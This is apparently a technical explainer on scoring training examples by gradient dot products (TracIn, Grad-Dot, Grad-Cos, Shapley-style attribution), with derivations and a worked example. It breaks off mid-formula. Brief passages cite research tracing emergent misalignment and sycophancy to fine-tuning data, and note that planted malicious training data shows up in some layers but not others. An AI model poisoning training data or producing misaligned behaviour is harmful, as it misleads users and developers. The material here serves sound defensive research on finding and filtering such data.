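# Scoring training examples by gradient dot products with validation examples: the first-order approximation, its symmetry and its cost

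## The question and the training terms it needs

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes its basic question as what effect each training example has on the model. One of the simplest methods in the field scores examples by dot products of gradients. Researchers use it to answer a narrower question: which training examples lowered, or would lower, a model's loss on the examples they care about? They often ask this about data they have not yet trained on. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example.

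One use is choosing data for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised set. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, take a small sample of the target task and search a large mixed collection for the examples that would help most with it. The same kind of score finds mislabelled data, and Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used it to find images whose labels they had deliberately changed. A related score helps to trace an unwanted behaviour to its source. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked which items of bad advice do most to make a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI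 from the Inside*, build their treatment of attribution around this last use. Developers who know which data produced a malicious behaviour can filter out that data before training the next model.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. We write $\theta$ for the whole list and $\ell(\theta, x)$ for the loss on example $x$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss. Language models usually train on the log-loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives about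 2.3, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

A training example $x$ is one whose effect we want to score, and a validation example $z$ is one on which we measure that effect. Many papers call $z$ a test example or a query, though Garima and colleagues point out that it need not come from a test set. The training pool is the full set of $N$ training examples to be scored. In their experiments, Jain and colleagues used a pool of 36,864 training examples and 1,024 validation examples.

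Computing a loss takes a forward pass: the input goes through the network layer by layer, an output comes out at the far end, and a comparison with the right answer gives the loss. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient of that loss. The gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little while all the others stayed put. A model with eight billion parameters therefore has gradients of eight billion numbers, one such list for each example, and the lists change whenever $\theta$ changes. The gradients of the two kinds of example are

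$$g_x = \nabla \ell(\theta, x), \qquad g_z = \nabla \ell(\theta, z).$$

The dot product of two lists of equal length is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the dot product of (2, −1, 3) and (1, 4, 2) is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4. When the lists are the loss gradients of two examples, a parameter adds a positive amount to the sum if a small change to it in one direction would lower both losses, and a negative amount if the change that lowers one loss would raise the other. Parameters with large entries in both gradients contribute the most.

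### Steps, minibatches and checkpoints

Since the gradient points towards higher loss, training moves the other way. A step of stochastic gradient descent on a single example $x$ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_x ,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. ("Stochastic" refers to the random choice of the example.) In practice each step uses a minibatch, a handful of examples drawn together, and subtracts $\eta$ times the average of their gradients. The backward pass normally delivers only that average, and getting at the separate gradients inside it costs extra.

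In their fine-tuning runs, Paulo and colleagues trained once through 5,900 examples of bad advice in minibatches of 16, which took about 369 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first ten steps and then fell linearly to zero. An example that happened to come near the end therefore got a much smaller step than it would have near the beginning.

An epoch is one pass through the data. During longer runs, people save copies of $\theta$, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can later use a checkpoint to compute the gradients at that point in training.

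Language-model experiments commonly vary this recipe by using the Adam optimiser or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Adam uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares to rescale the step separately for each parameter. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Paulo and colleagues used both, and computed gradients only for the added matrices.

### Retraining without the example

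The direct way to find out what $x$ did for $z$ is to take $x$ away. Train the model once on everything and once on everything except $x$, and compare the two final losses on $z$:

$$\text{LOO}(x, z) = \ell(\theta_{\setminus x}, z) - \ell(\theta_{\text{full}}, z).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{full}}$ and $\theta_{\setminus x}$ are the final parameters of the runs with and without $x$. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. A positive value means that the model does worse on $z$ without $x$, so $x$ was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression and consider simplicity its greatest strength. It works with any kind of model, and a layperson can understand it. Many of the methods that need less computation are designed to approximate it.

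It also takes a great deal of compute. Each example needs its own training run, and the full data needs one more, which makes $N + 1$ in all. For the pool that Jain and colleagues used, that would be 36,865 fine-tuning runs of Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The runs are independent, so somebody with enough machines could do them in parallel. If they kept all the resulting models, they could then compute the effect on any new validation example with forward passes alone.

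The other fault is noise. Training the same model twice on the same data generally gives two different models, because the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data are random. This also happens with LoRA, because one of its added matrices starts out random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the spread between fine-tuning runs that differed only in that matrix and the order of the data was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, that differed only in their random seed but whose test accuracy differed by more than 1%.

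All of that is variation with no change to the data at all, and the effect of removing one example has to stand out against it. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, checked whether it does, on image sets small enough for them to leave out every training image in turn: 150 handwritten digits from three classes, and 500 pictures from CIFAR-10. For each image they trained ten times with it and ten times without it, from different random starting points, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. Then they computed a p-value for the effect on each test image, that is, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true average effect were zero. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05. The average over all pairs was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. (With no real effects anywhere,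 a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

Holding the starting point fixed and varying only the order of the data lowered the average to 0.025 for the digits, but only to 0.487 for CIFAR-10. When Nguyen and colleagues tuned a larger network, a vision transformer, with LoRA on the same digits, the average rose to 0.786, even with the starting point fixed. They found some pairs of images with a steady effect across runs, but such pairs were rare. These data sets are tiny, and the effect of removing one image from 150 ought to be easier to detect than the effect of removing one example from 36,864.

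Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, so halving the error takes four times as much training. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 sequences from a training set of 1,024, using GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run had the same starting parameters and the same minibatches in the same order, except that the minibatch with the missing sequence held seven sequences instead of eight. This pairing should cancel much of the noise, but they still averaged over all 50 seeds. Doing the same for all 1,024 sequences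 would take 51,250 runs.

The average effect across training runs can also hide differences that matter. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case with two suspect examples. Dropping the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and dropping the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the mean effect is the same. Dropping the first is the better choice for someone who will retrain only once, but someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model should drop the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar grounds that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of trained models shifts. In its toy regression problem, removing one data point changes the average prediction only modestly but makes the predictions much more uncertain. Panda and colleagues estimate that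 measuring such distributions directly takes hundreds of retrainings with and without the data in question, and Barez and colleagues still count variability between runs among the field's unsolved problems.

Researchers remove many examples at once to get a clearer signal. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a way to do this for traits such as sycophancy, which is to score the examples, filter out the highest or the lowest, retrain, and see how the trait changes. Paulo and colleagues did the same with a fifth of their bad-advice examples, about 1,180, and trained on every filtered set 12 times, using four initialisations with three shuffles each. When they removed a random fifth as a control, the rate of harmful answers stayed at about 45%. If removing 1,180 random examples hardly changes a model, the effect of removing just one is unlikely to be visible.

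Redundancy probably explains part of this. Garima and colleagues note that when a data set contains several near copies of an example, deleting one of them will probably change nothing, even though the copies together matter a lot. So even a precisely measured leave-one-out effect of zero does not prove that the model learned nothing from the example.

The shortcut avoids rerunning the training. It holds the model's parameters fixed and estimates how much a single training step on $x$ would lower the loss on $z$. For a small step, this is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of $g_x$ and $g_z$. Computing the score involves no random initialization or data shuffling, so the same pair of examples gets the same score every time, although a model from another training run would give a different one.

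## How one training step changes the loss on a validation example

Write $\theta_x$ for the parameters after a single training step on $x$:

$$\theta_x = \theta - \eta\, g_x .$$

The step changes the loss on $z$ from $\ell(\theta, z)$ to $\ell(\theta_x, z)$. We can measure the drop by taking the step and running the model on $z$ again, but we would have to do this separately for every training example. Jain and colleagues point out that scoring a whole pool this way takes $N+1$ evaluations of the full validation set, or about 37.7 million forward passes for their pool. A Taylor expansion estimates the drop without taking any of the steps.

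### From the step to the score

Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature at that point. If the parameters change by a small amount $d$, the loss on $z$ becomes

$$\ell(\theta + d, z) = \ell(\theta, z) + g_z \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H_z\, d + \dots$$

The matrix $H_z$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z$. It has one row and one column per parameter, and its entries are second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The product $d^\top H_z\, d$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of $d$ times the squared length of $d$.

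A training step on $x$ changes the parameters by $d = -\eta\, g_x$. Putting this into the expansion and rearranging gives the drop:

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) = \eta\, g_z \cdot g_x \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_x^\top H_z\, g_x \;+\; \dots$$

The terms left out shrink at least as fast as $\eta^3$. Keeping only the first term gives the gradient-alignment score:

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) \approx \eta\, g_z \cdot g_x .$$

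The formula stays the same if $x$ and $z$ trade places, which later turns out to be useful.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) derived the same dot product differently in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. They gave each example in a minibatch a weight, set all the weights to zero, and took the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the weight on $x$. This derivative is proportional to $-g_z \cdot g_x$. It is exact for infinitely small changes in the weight, and becomes an approximation only when used to predict the result of a step of ordinary size.

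*ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this derivation to choose training data for a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It defines the score as the change in loss instead of the drop, so its formula has a minus sign and a helpful example has a negative score. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

### When the next term is small

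The score grows in proportion to $\eta$ and the curvature term in proportion to $\eta^2$. The size of one relative to the other is

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{g_x^\top H_z\, g_x}{g_z \cdot g_x} .$$

This ratio is small if the learning rate is low, the loss on $z$ is nearly linear along the direction of the step, and the dot product is not close to zero. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the relative error can be huge even though the predicted and true changes are both tiny. This may not matter much for ranking a pool, since such examples end up in the middle of the list.

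There is also a guarantee for the sign. Suppose that the curvature of the loss on $z$ never exceeds some number $L$ in any direction, and write $\lVert g_x \rVert$ for the length of $g_x$. If the dot product is positive, the step on $x$ is certain to lower the loss on $z$ as long as

$$\eta < \frac{2\, g_z \cdot g_x}{L\, \lVert g_x \rVert^2} .$$

Ren and colleagues prove a related result for their training method, which weights each example in a minibatch by its score and ignores those with negative scores. If no training gradient is longer than $\sigma$ and the minibatch has $n$ examples, the validation loss never rises as long as the learning rate is at most $2n/(L\sigma^2)$. For a large network, $L$ is generally unknown, so these bounds are of little help in choosing a learning rate.

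### Positive, zero and negative scores

A positive score predicts that a step on $x$ will lower the loss on $z$, and a negative score predicts that the step will raise it. Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. They preferred these words to "helpful" and "harmful" because the validation example may be mislabeled, in which case its proponents help the model learn a wrong answer.

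An opponent can also be a correctly labeled example. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia entries by type and looked for the strongest opponents of the entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. They summed scores over six checkpoints and used only the last layer's gradients. After removing training examples that the model got wrong, they were left with three correctly labeled artists: a Polish poet who was also a politician, a pop singer who had gone into politics, and an Irish musician. Presumably the two politicians among them taught the model that political words can go with the label "artist", which is unhelpful for classifying Azaña.

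Conflicts of this kind are very common in language models. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on individual tokens while training models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Early in training, progress slowed abruptly. By the end of that slowdown, the loss was rising on some tokens almost as much as it fell on others over stretches of many steps, so the net change was only about 5% of all the rises and falls added together. They attribute this mainly to gradients that point in opposing directions.

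A score of zero means that the gradients are perpendicular or that one of them is zero, for example because the model already gets that example exactly right. The loss on $z$ then doesn't change to first order, but the curvature term may still raise it a little.

The score depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. The score of an example with itself is $\eta \lVert g_x \rVert^2$, which is never negative and is large when the model is badly wrong about the example. Garima and colleagues used this self-score to search for wrong labels. Because its gradient is long, a misclassified training example may also appear as a strong proponent or opponent of many unrelated validation examples. Garima and colleagues therefore removed such examples from the lists for Azaña and others.

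In language data, longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so ranking by the plain dot product favours short texts. Wu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each gradient by its norm. This turns the dot product into the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which can rank examples but no longer predicts how far the loss will fall.

### Many validation examples at once

Usually the aim is to lower the average loss on a validation set $z_1, \dots, z_m$. Because the dot product is linear, the average score is the score with the average gradient:

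$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta\, g_{z_i} \cdot g_x = \eta\, \bar{g} \cdot g_x, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{z_i} .$$

Backward passes compute averages like $\bar{g}$ directly. For Jain and colleagues' pool, using the average cuts the number of dot products from about 37.7 million to 36,864.

The average score doesn't show which validation examples benefit. A training example that helps half the validation set and hurts the other half equally has an average score of zero, as does one that has no effect. Wu and colleagues wanted data that would be useful for many tasks, so they averaged the scores separately for each task. They then counted the tasks for which each training example scored in the top fifth, and selected the examples with the highest counts.

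### A worked example

Suppose a model with two parameters, $\theta$, predicts $\theta \cdot a$ for an input with features $a$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta \cdot a - y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. The gradient is the error times the features, $(\theta \cdot a - y)\, a$. Training starts from $\theta = (0, 0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

The training example $x$ has features (1, 2) and target 2. The model predicts 0, so the error is −2 and the gradient is

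$$g_x = -2 \times (1, 2) = (-2, -4).$$

The validation example $z$ has features (1, 0) and target 1. The error is −1, and

$$g_z = -1 \times (1, 0) = (-1, 0).$$

The dot product is $(-1)(-2) + (0)(-4) = 2$, so the predicted drop is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

We can check this by taking the step. The new parameters are $(0, 0) - 0.1 \times (-2, -4) = (0.2, 0.4)$, and the prediction for $z$ rises from 0 to 0.2. The loss on $z$ falls from $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^2 = 0.5$ to $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$, a true drop of 0.18.

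The curvature term accounts for the missing 0.02. The Hessian of the loss on $z$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so $g_x^\top H_z\, g_x = (-2)^2 = 4$, and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 \times 4 = 0.02$. The loss is quadratic in the parameters, so there are no further terms, and the true drop is exactly $2\eta - 2\eta^2$ for any learning rate:

| Learning rate | Predicted drop | True drop |
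|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the predicted drop ten times smaller and the error a hundred times smaller, so the relative error falls from about 11% to about 1%. At a learning rate of 0.5, the step reduces the loss on $z$ to zero, but the formula predicts a drop of twice the original loss. At 1, the model overshoots the right answer by as much as it originally fell short, so the loss is unchanged. At any larger learning rate, a step on this proponent would raise the loss on $z$.

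Since each gradient is an error times a list of features, the score splits into parts:

$$\eta\, g_x \cdot g_z = \eta \times \text{error}_x \times \text{error}_z \times (a_x \cdot a_z).$$

Here the score is $0.1 \times (-2) \times (-1) \times 1 = 0.2$. The score multiplies the two errors by the similarity of the two inputs. If the inputs are similar and the model errs in the same direction on both, correcting one prediction also improves the other. If the target of $z$ were −1 instead of 1, the errors would have opposite signs and the score would be −0.2, while the loss would actually rise by 0.22. If the target were 0, the model would already predict $z$ correctly and the score would be zero, but the step would still push the prediction to 0.2 and raise the loss by 0.02.

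Deep networks have a similar structure. For a network of fully connected layers, Ren and colleagues write the dot product as a sum over the layers. Each layer's term is the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity of their loss gradients at its output. The features are now the outputs of earlier layers, so two examples whose raw inputs look quite different can count as similar.

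### Several examples in one step

If a minibatch step averages the gradients of $b$ examples, the predicted drop is the average of their scores, and each example's share is $\tfrac{\eta}{b}\, g_z \cdot g_x$. The first-order formula is convenient partly because it gives these shares. Garima and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the members of a minibatch.

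In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) use the Shapley value to divide a step's change in validation loss among the examples in the minibatch. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that credits each player with the amount they add, on average, to every possible group of the others. To first order, the scores add up, so an example's Shapley value for one step is its own score. (They absorb the factor $1/b$ into the learning rate.) When they include the curvature term, an example's share also depends on the rest of the minibatch.

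Near copies then share the credit for reducing the loss. In the worked example, suppose the step adds the gradients of two copies of $x$. The prediction for $z$ rises to 0.4 and the loss falls by 0.32. Split equally, this gives each copy 0.16, while a single copy would get 0.18. The first-order score would give each copy 0.2 whether there is one copy or two.

### How accurate the approximation is over one step

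Garima and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network of 240,000 parameters. At every training step, they compared the actual change in loss on each of 100 random test images with the change predicted from the whole minibatch. The correlation was 0.978, but correlation does not detect predictions that are consistently too large or too small by the same factor. The test also measured only the combined effect of each minibatch, not the effects of individual examples.

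Wang and colleagues measured the approximation error using GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They drew 20 random subsets of a training minibatch, computed how a plain gradient step on each subset would change the validation loss, and compared the result with the prediction. At a learning rate of 0.001, the relative error was generally under 5% for the first-order formula and under 2% with the curvature term. At 0.0001, it was under 10% and under 4%. These averages exclude 20% of the values as outliers, because the relative error becomes very large when the true change is close to zero.

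Oddly, the error was larger at the lower learning rate, the opposite of what the worked example shows. Wang and colleagues point out that they divide the error by the true change, which is smaller at that rate. But the error of the Taylor expansion should shrink even faster than the true change, so numerical error, which they also mention, is the more likely cause. If so, the figures for the learning rate of 0.0001 partly reflect the limits of computer arithmetic.

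Both models are small by today's standards; Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as this GPT-2. Newer measurements mostly agree with the older ones, although none repeats the same test on a large model. Mircea and colleagues took the updates their language models made in training and compared the actual change in each token's loss with a first-order estimate. Computing a gradient for every token would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the slope by moving the parameters a little way along the update and recomputing the losses. After the early slowdown in training, the correlation between the actual and estimated changes was close to 1. The curvature along the updates peaked before the slowdown and then fell, so the approximation is probably least reliable near the start of training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which uses a different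 analysis, also reports that the second-order term had limited impact on individual data points.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested where the approximation stops working by moving the weights of a single layer in the direction that most increases the model's raw score for a target token. The first-order prediction matched the actual change well up to a step length of 0.01 but was inaccurate at 0.1. These step lengths are distances in parameter space, so they are not comparable with learning rates. The test measured the effect of an example's gradient on that same example, which is an easier case than the effect of $x$ on $z$.

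The most recent evidence is indirect. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used the first-order estimate and some further assumptions to work out how the best learning rate should change with the number of layers being trained. The resulting rules roughly matched the best learning rates in their experiments. Their estimate uses the optimiser's actual update, which differs from $\eta\, g_x$.

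### When the real step is not a gradient step

The derivation assumes a plain gradient step, but most language models are trained with Adam. Taylor's theorem still applies to any small update $\theta \to \theta - \eta u$, and the predicted drop in validation loss is $\eta\, g_z \cdot u$. With Adam, however, $u$ is no longer $g_x$.

Adam's update can differ greatly from a plain gradient step. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, so every parameter moves by about $\eta$. In the worked example with $\eta = 0.1$, the step goes to (0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.2, 0.4), and the loss on $z$ falls by 0.095. The formula with the real update predicts a fall of 0.1, while the plain score predicts 0.2. If the gradient of $x$ were a hundred times longer, its plain score would be a hundred times higher, but Adam's first step would be the same.

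Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, compared scores with the true contributions of examples under Adam. They report two correlations for the score based on plain gradient steps, about 0.11 and about 0.74, both much worse than the one-step results above. A version that models Adam's update had a correlation of more than 0.99. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with Adam, but their error test applied plain gradient steps, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the score is for the steps the model actually took.

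Rounding can also change the step. To save memory, some people store the weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. A weight of 1 in this format cannot change by 0.001, because the result rounds back to 1. Chen and colleagues found that when they applied updates directly to such weights, the share of the predicted drop that remained after rounding grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate before levelling off. Below the learning rate where it levels off, the score overstates the drop more as the learning rate gets lower. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates avoids the problem.

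### One step is not a training run

All of these measurements concern the loss immediately after a step. In a training run, thousands of steps may follow, each starting from parameters that the step on $x$ has shifted. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed an example from one step of a run, repeated all the later steps, and recorded how the final loss on $z$ changed. They then tried to predict this change with a first-order method that models Adam and follows the shift through every later step, which the gradient-alignment score does not do.

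When only a few training steps remained, their method ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried. Over whole runs of a small MNIST network, the rank correlation was 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.205 at 0.001. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.665 at the lowest learning rate to 0.276 at the highest. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors build up until the end of training.

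## Adding up the scores over a training run

Deng and colleagues followed the effect of one step through every later step. Garima and colleagues introduced a simpler method, TracIn, which scores a training example by adding up the changes in loss at the steps that used it. The score leaves out how those steps altered the rest of the run.

### The ideal score

Suppose that training uses one example at a time. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters just before step $t$ and $x_t$ for the example used at that step. TracIn's ideal score adds up the actual drops in the loss on $z$ at the steps that used $x$:

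$$\text{TracInIdeal}(x, z) = \sum_{t:\, x_t = x} \big[\ell(\theta_t, z) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z)\big].$$

Adding up these scores for all the training examples covers every step exactly once. The loss after each step then cancels against the loss before the next one, and only the first and last losses remain:

$$\sum_{x} \text{TracInIdeal}(x, z) = \ell(\theta_0, z) - \ell(\theta_T, z).$$

The scores therefore add up to exactly the total improvement on $z$. This holds for any learning rate, because the score uses the actual losses without approximation.

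We can see this by extending the worked example. Add a second training example $x'$ with features (1, −1) and target 1, and train on $x$, then $x'$, then $x$ again, with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Step | Example | True drop in loss on $z$ | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 2 | $x'$ | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| 3 | $x$ | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Total | | 0.339 | 0.372 |

The ideal scores are 0.250 for $x$ and 0.089 for $x'$, which add up to the whole fall in the loss, from 0.5 to 0.161. Leave-one-out effects do not add up to the whole fall. Here they are 0.244 and 0.084, or 0.327 in total before rounding. Removing $x$ also changes the effect of the step on $x'$, which now starts from different parameters and lowers the loss by 0.095 instead of 0.089. TracIn leaves out such indirect effects, so an example that mainly makes later examples more useful gets no credit for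 that.

The ideal score has two practical drawbacks. Someone has to choose $z$ before training starts to measure its loss at every step. The score also assumes that each step trains on a single example, and almost nobody trains large models that way.

### Minibatches and checkpoints

Hammoudeh and Lowd explain why an equal split of each minibatch's effect would not work: they note that it would give the examples that raised the loss as much credit as those that lowered it. Garima and colleagues use the first-order shares instead. If each minibatch $B_t$ has $b$ examples, the score becomes

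$$\text{TracIn}(x, z) = \sum_{t:\, x \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, g_x \cdot g_z ,$$

with both gradients taken at $\theta_t$. This assumes that the steps are small and that each update is a plain average of gradients times the learning rate. The scores now add up to the total improvement only approximately. In the table, they overstate it by about 10%.

The scores also depend partly on chance. Two identical training examples usually land in different minibatches, so the model has different parameters when it trains on each. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the two examples' scores can differ by several orders of magnitude.

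Computing this sum requires the parameters at every step and a record of every minibatch. TracInCP, the version that Garima and colleagues recommend in practice, needs only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, x) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z).$$

At each checkpoint, the formula scores the whole training pool, including examples not used recently. The derivation assumes that between checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It also uses the gradients at the next checkpoint in place of those at the step that used $x$. The formula omits $1/b$, which would only rescale all the scores equally.

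Identical examples now get identical scores. The formula also works for data the model was not trained on. It estimates how much $x$ would have helped if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint, which is closer to what someone choosing new data wants to know. However, Wang and colleagues point out that the result can differ considerably from the sum over all steps and depends heavily on the choice of checkpoints.

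Garima and colleagues compared the checkpoint sum with the full sum on MNIST. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last checkpoint did, and using more checkpoints improved the agreement. The best checkpoints came from periods when the loss was falling fast. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, when the gradients are tiny.

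### Finding wrong labels

The main test of TracInCP was a search for mislabelled images. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000 images. Each new label was the wrong class that a model trained on the correct data considered most likely. They then trained ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers, on the altered data and ranked the images by their scores with themselves:

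$$\text{TracInCP}(x, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, x) \rVert^2 .$$

A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from similar images, so the example's gradient tends to be large. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels, compared with under 50% for the two rival methods and 20% for a random ranking. One of the rival methods was influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving one example out of training.

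The gradients covered only the network's last layer. Influence functions had the same restriction, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but it does not show how well gradients from the whole network would perform. TracIn also outperformed both other methods on MNIST, where the network was small enough to use all its parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that using only the last layer can miss a lot, because some attacks that plant malicious training data show up clearly there but others are visible only in the first layer.

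A more basic limitation is that a self-score depends only on the length of a gradient. The test shows that long gradients are a good sign of wrong labels, but it gives little evidence about whether the dot product of two different examples' gradients correctly predicts the effect of one example on the other.

By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of the altered training set, including nearly all the wrong labels, so the gradients of the mislabelled examples were presumably small. This may be why earlier checkpoints help. Different checkpoints also pick out different mistakes. The top tenth of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th epoch and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. Weighting all the checkpoints equally produced similar results to weighting them by learning rate.

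### Using only the final model

People who download a finished model often have no earlier checkpoints. They can still take the dot product at the final parameters, a method called Grad-Dot:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(x, z) = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, x) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z).$$

Grad-Dot is TracInCP with one checkpoint and without the learning rate, which does not affect the ranking. It can misrepresent what happened in training. In the worked example, Grad-Dot gives $x$ a score of 0.32 and $x'$ a score of 0.61, although $x$ did almost three times as much to reduce the loss on $z$. By the end of training, the error on $x$ has shrunk from −2 to −0.56, so its gradient is small, while the error on $x'$ is slightly larger than at the start.

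Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that Grad-Dot is better understood as an estimate of how sensitive the finished model would be to $x$ if training continued. They tested this by training finished models further with and without selected examples, averaging over 100 random orderings of the data. On tables of numerical data, Grad-Dot often matched the measured effects well at first, but the match weakened as training went on. The match was much poorer for an image classifier and a language model trained to recognise sentiment.

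Grad-Cos scales both gradients to length one, as Wu and colleagues did:

$$\text{Grad-Cos}(x, z) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_z}{\lVert g_x \rVert\, \lVert g_z \rVert} .$$

For a single $z$, dividing by $\lVert g_z \rVert$ changes every score by the same factor, so only the division by $\lVert g_x \rVert$ can alter the ranking. This division removes the advantage of training examples with long gradients. Without it, examples that the model already predicts confidently look unimportant because their gradients are short, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a "low-loss penalty". They divide by both norms at every checkpoint of TracInCP and call the result gradient aggregated similarity.

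In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) used Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot to explain a classifier's predictions, and checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the predicted class. On average, it did 99.6% of the time for Grad-Cos and 70.1% for Grad-Dot. In a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. The averages were 75.3% for Grad-Cos and 40.3% for Grad-Dot.

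But a same-class example may not be the one that lowers the loss most. The length of $g_x$ determines how far a step on $x$ moves the parameters, and Grad-Cos discards it. In the worked example, the cosine with $z$ is 0.45 for $x$ and 0.71 for $x'$ throughout training, so Grad-Cos ranks $x'$ higher. Yet at the start, a step on $x$ lowers the loss on $z$ by 0.18 and a step on $x'$ by only 0.095. Wei and colleagues found that Grad-Dot generally matched the effects of further training better than Grad-Cos did, and their derivation gives no reason to scale the gradients. Grad-Cos seems better for finding similar examples, and Grad-Dot for predicting changes in loss.

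### Shapley values within one run

Wang and colleagues derived TracIn's sum from game theory. Calculating an ordinary Shapley value for training data would require retraining the model on every possible subset of the data. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, instead calculates Shapley values for each training step and adds them up.

For each subset $S$ of a minibatch, they ask how the loss on $z$ would change if the step used only the examples in $S$, starting from the parameters that the real run had reached. To first order, the drop is

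$$U(S) = \eta \sum_{j \in S} g_j \cdot g_z ,$$

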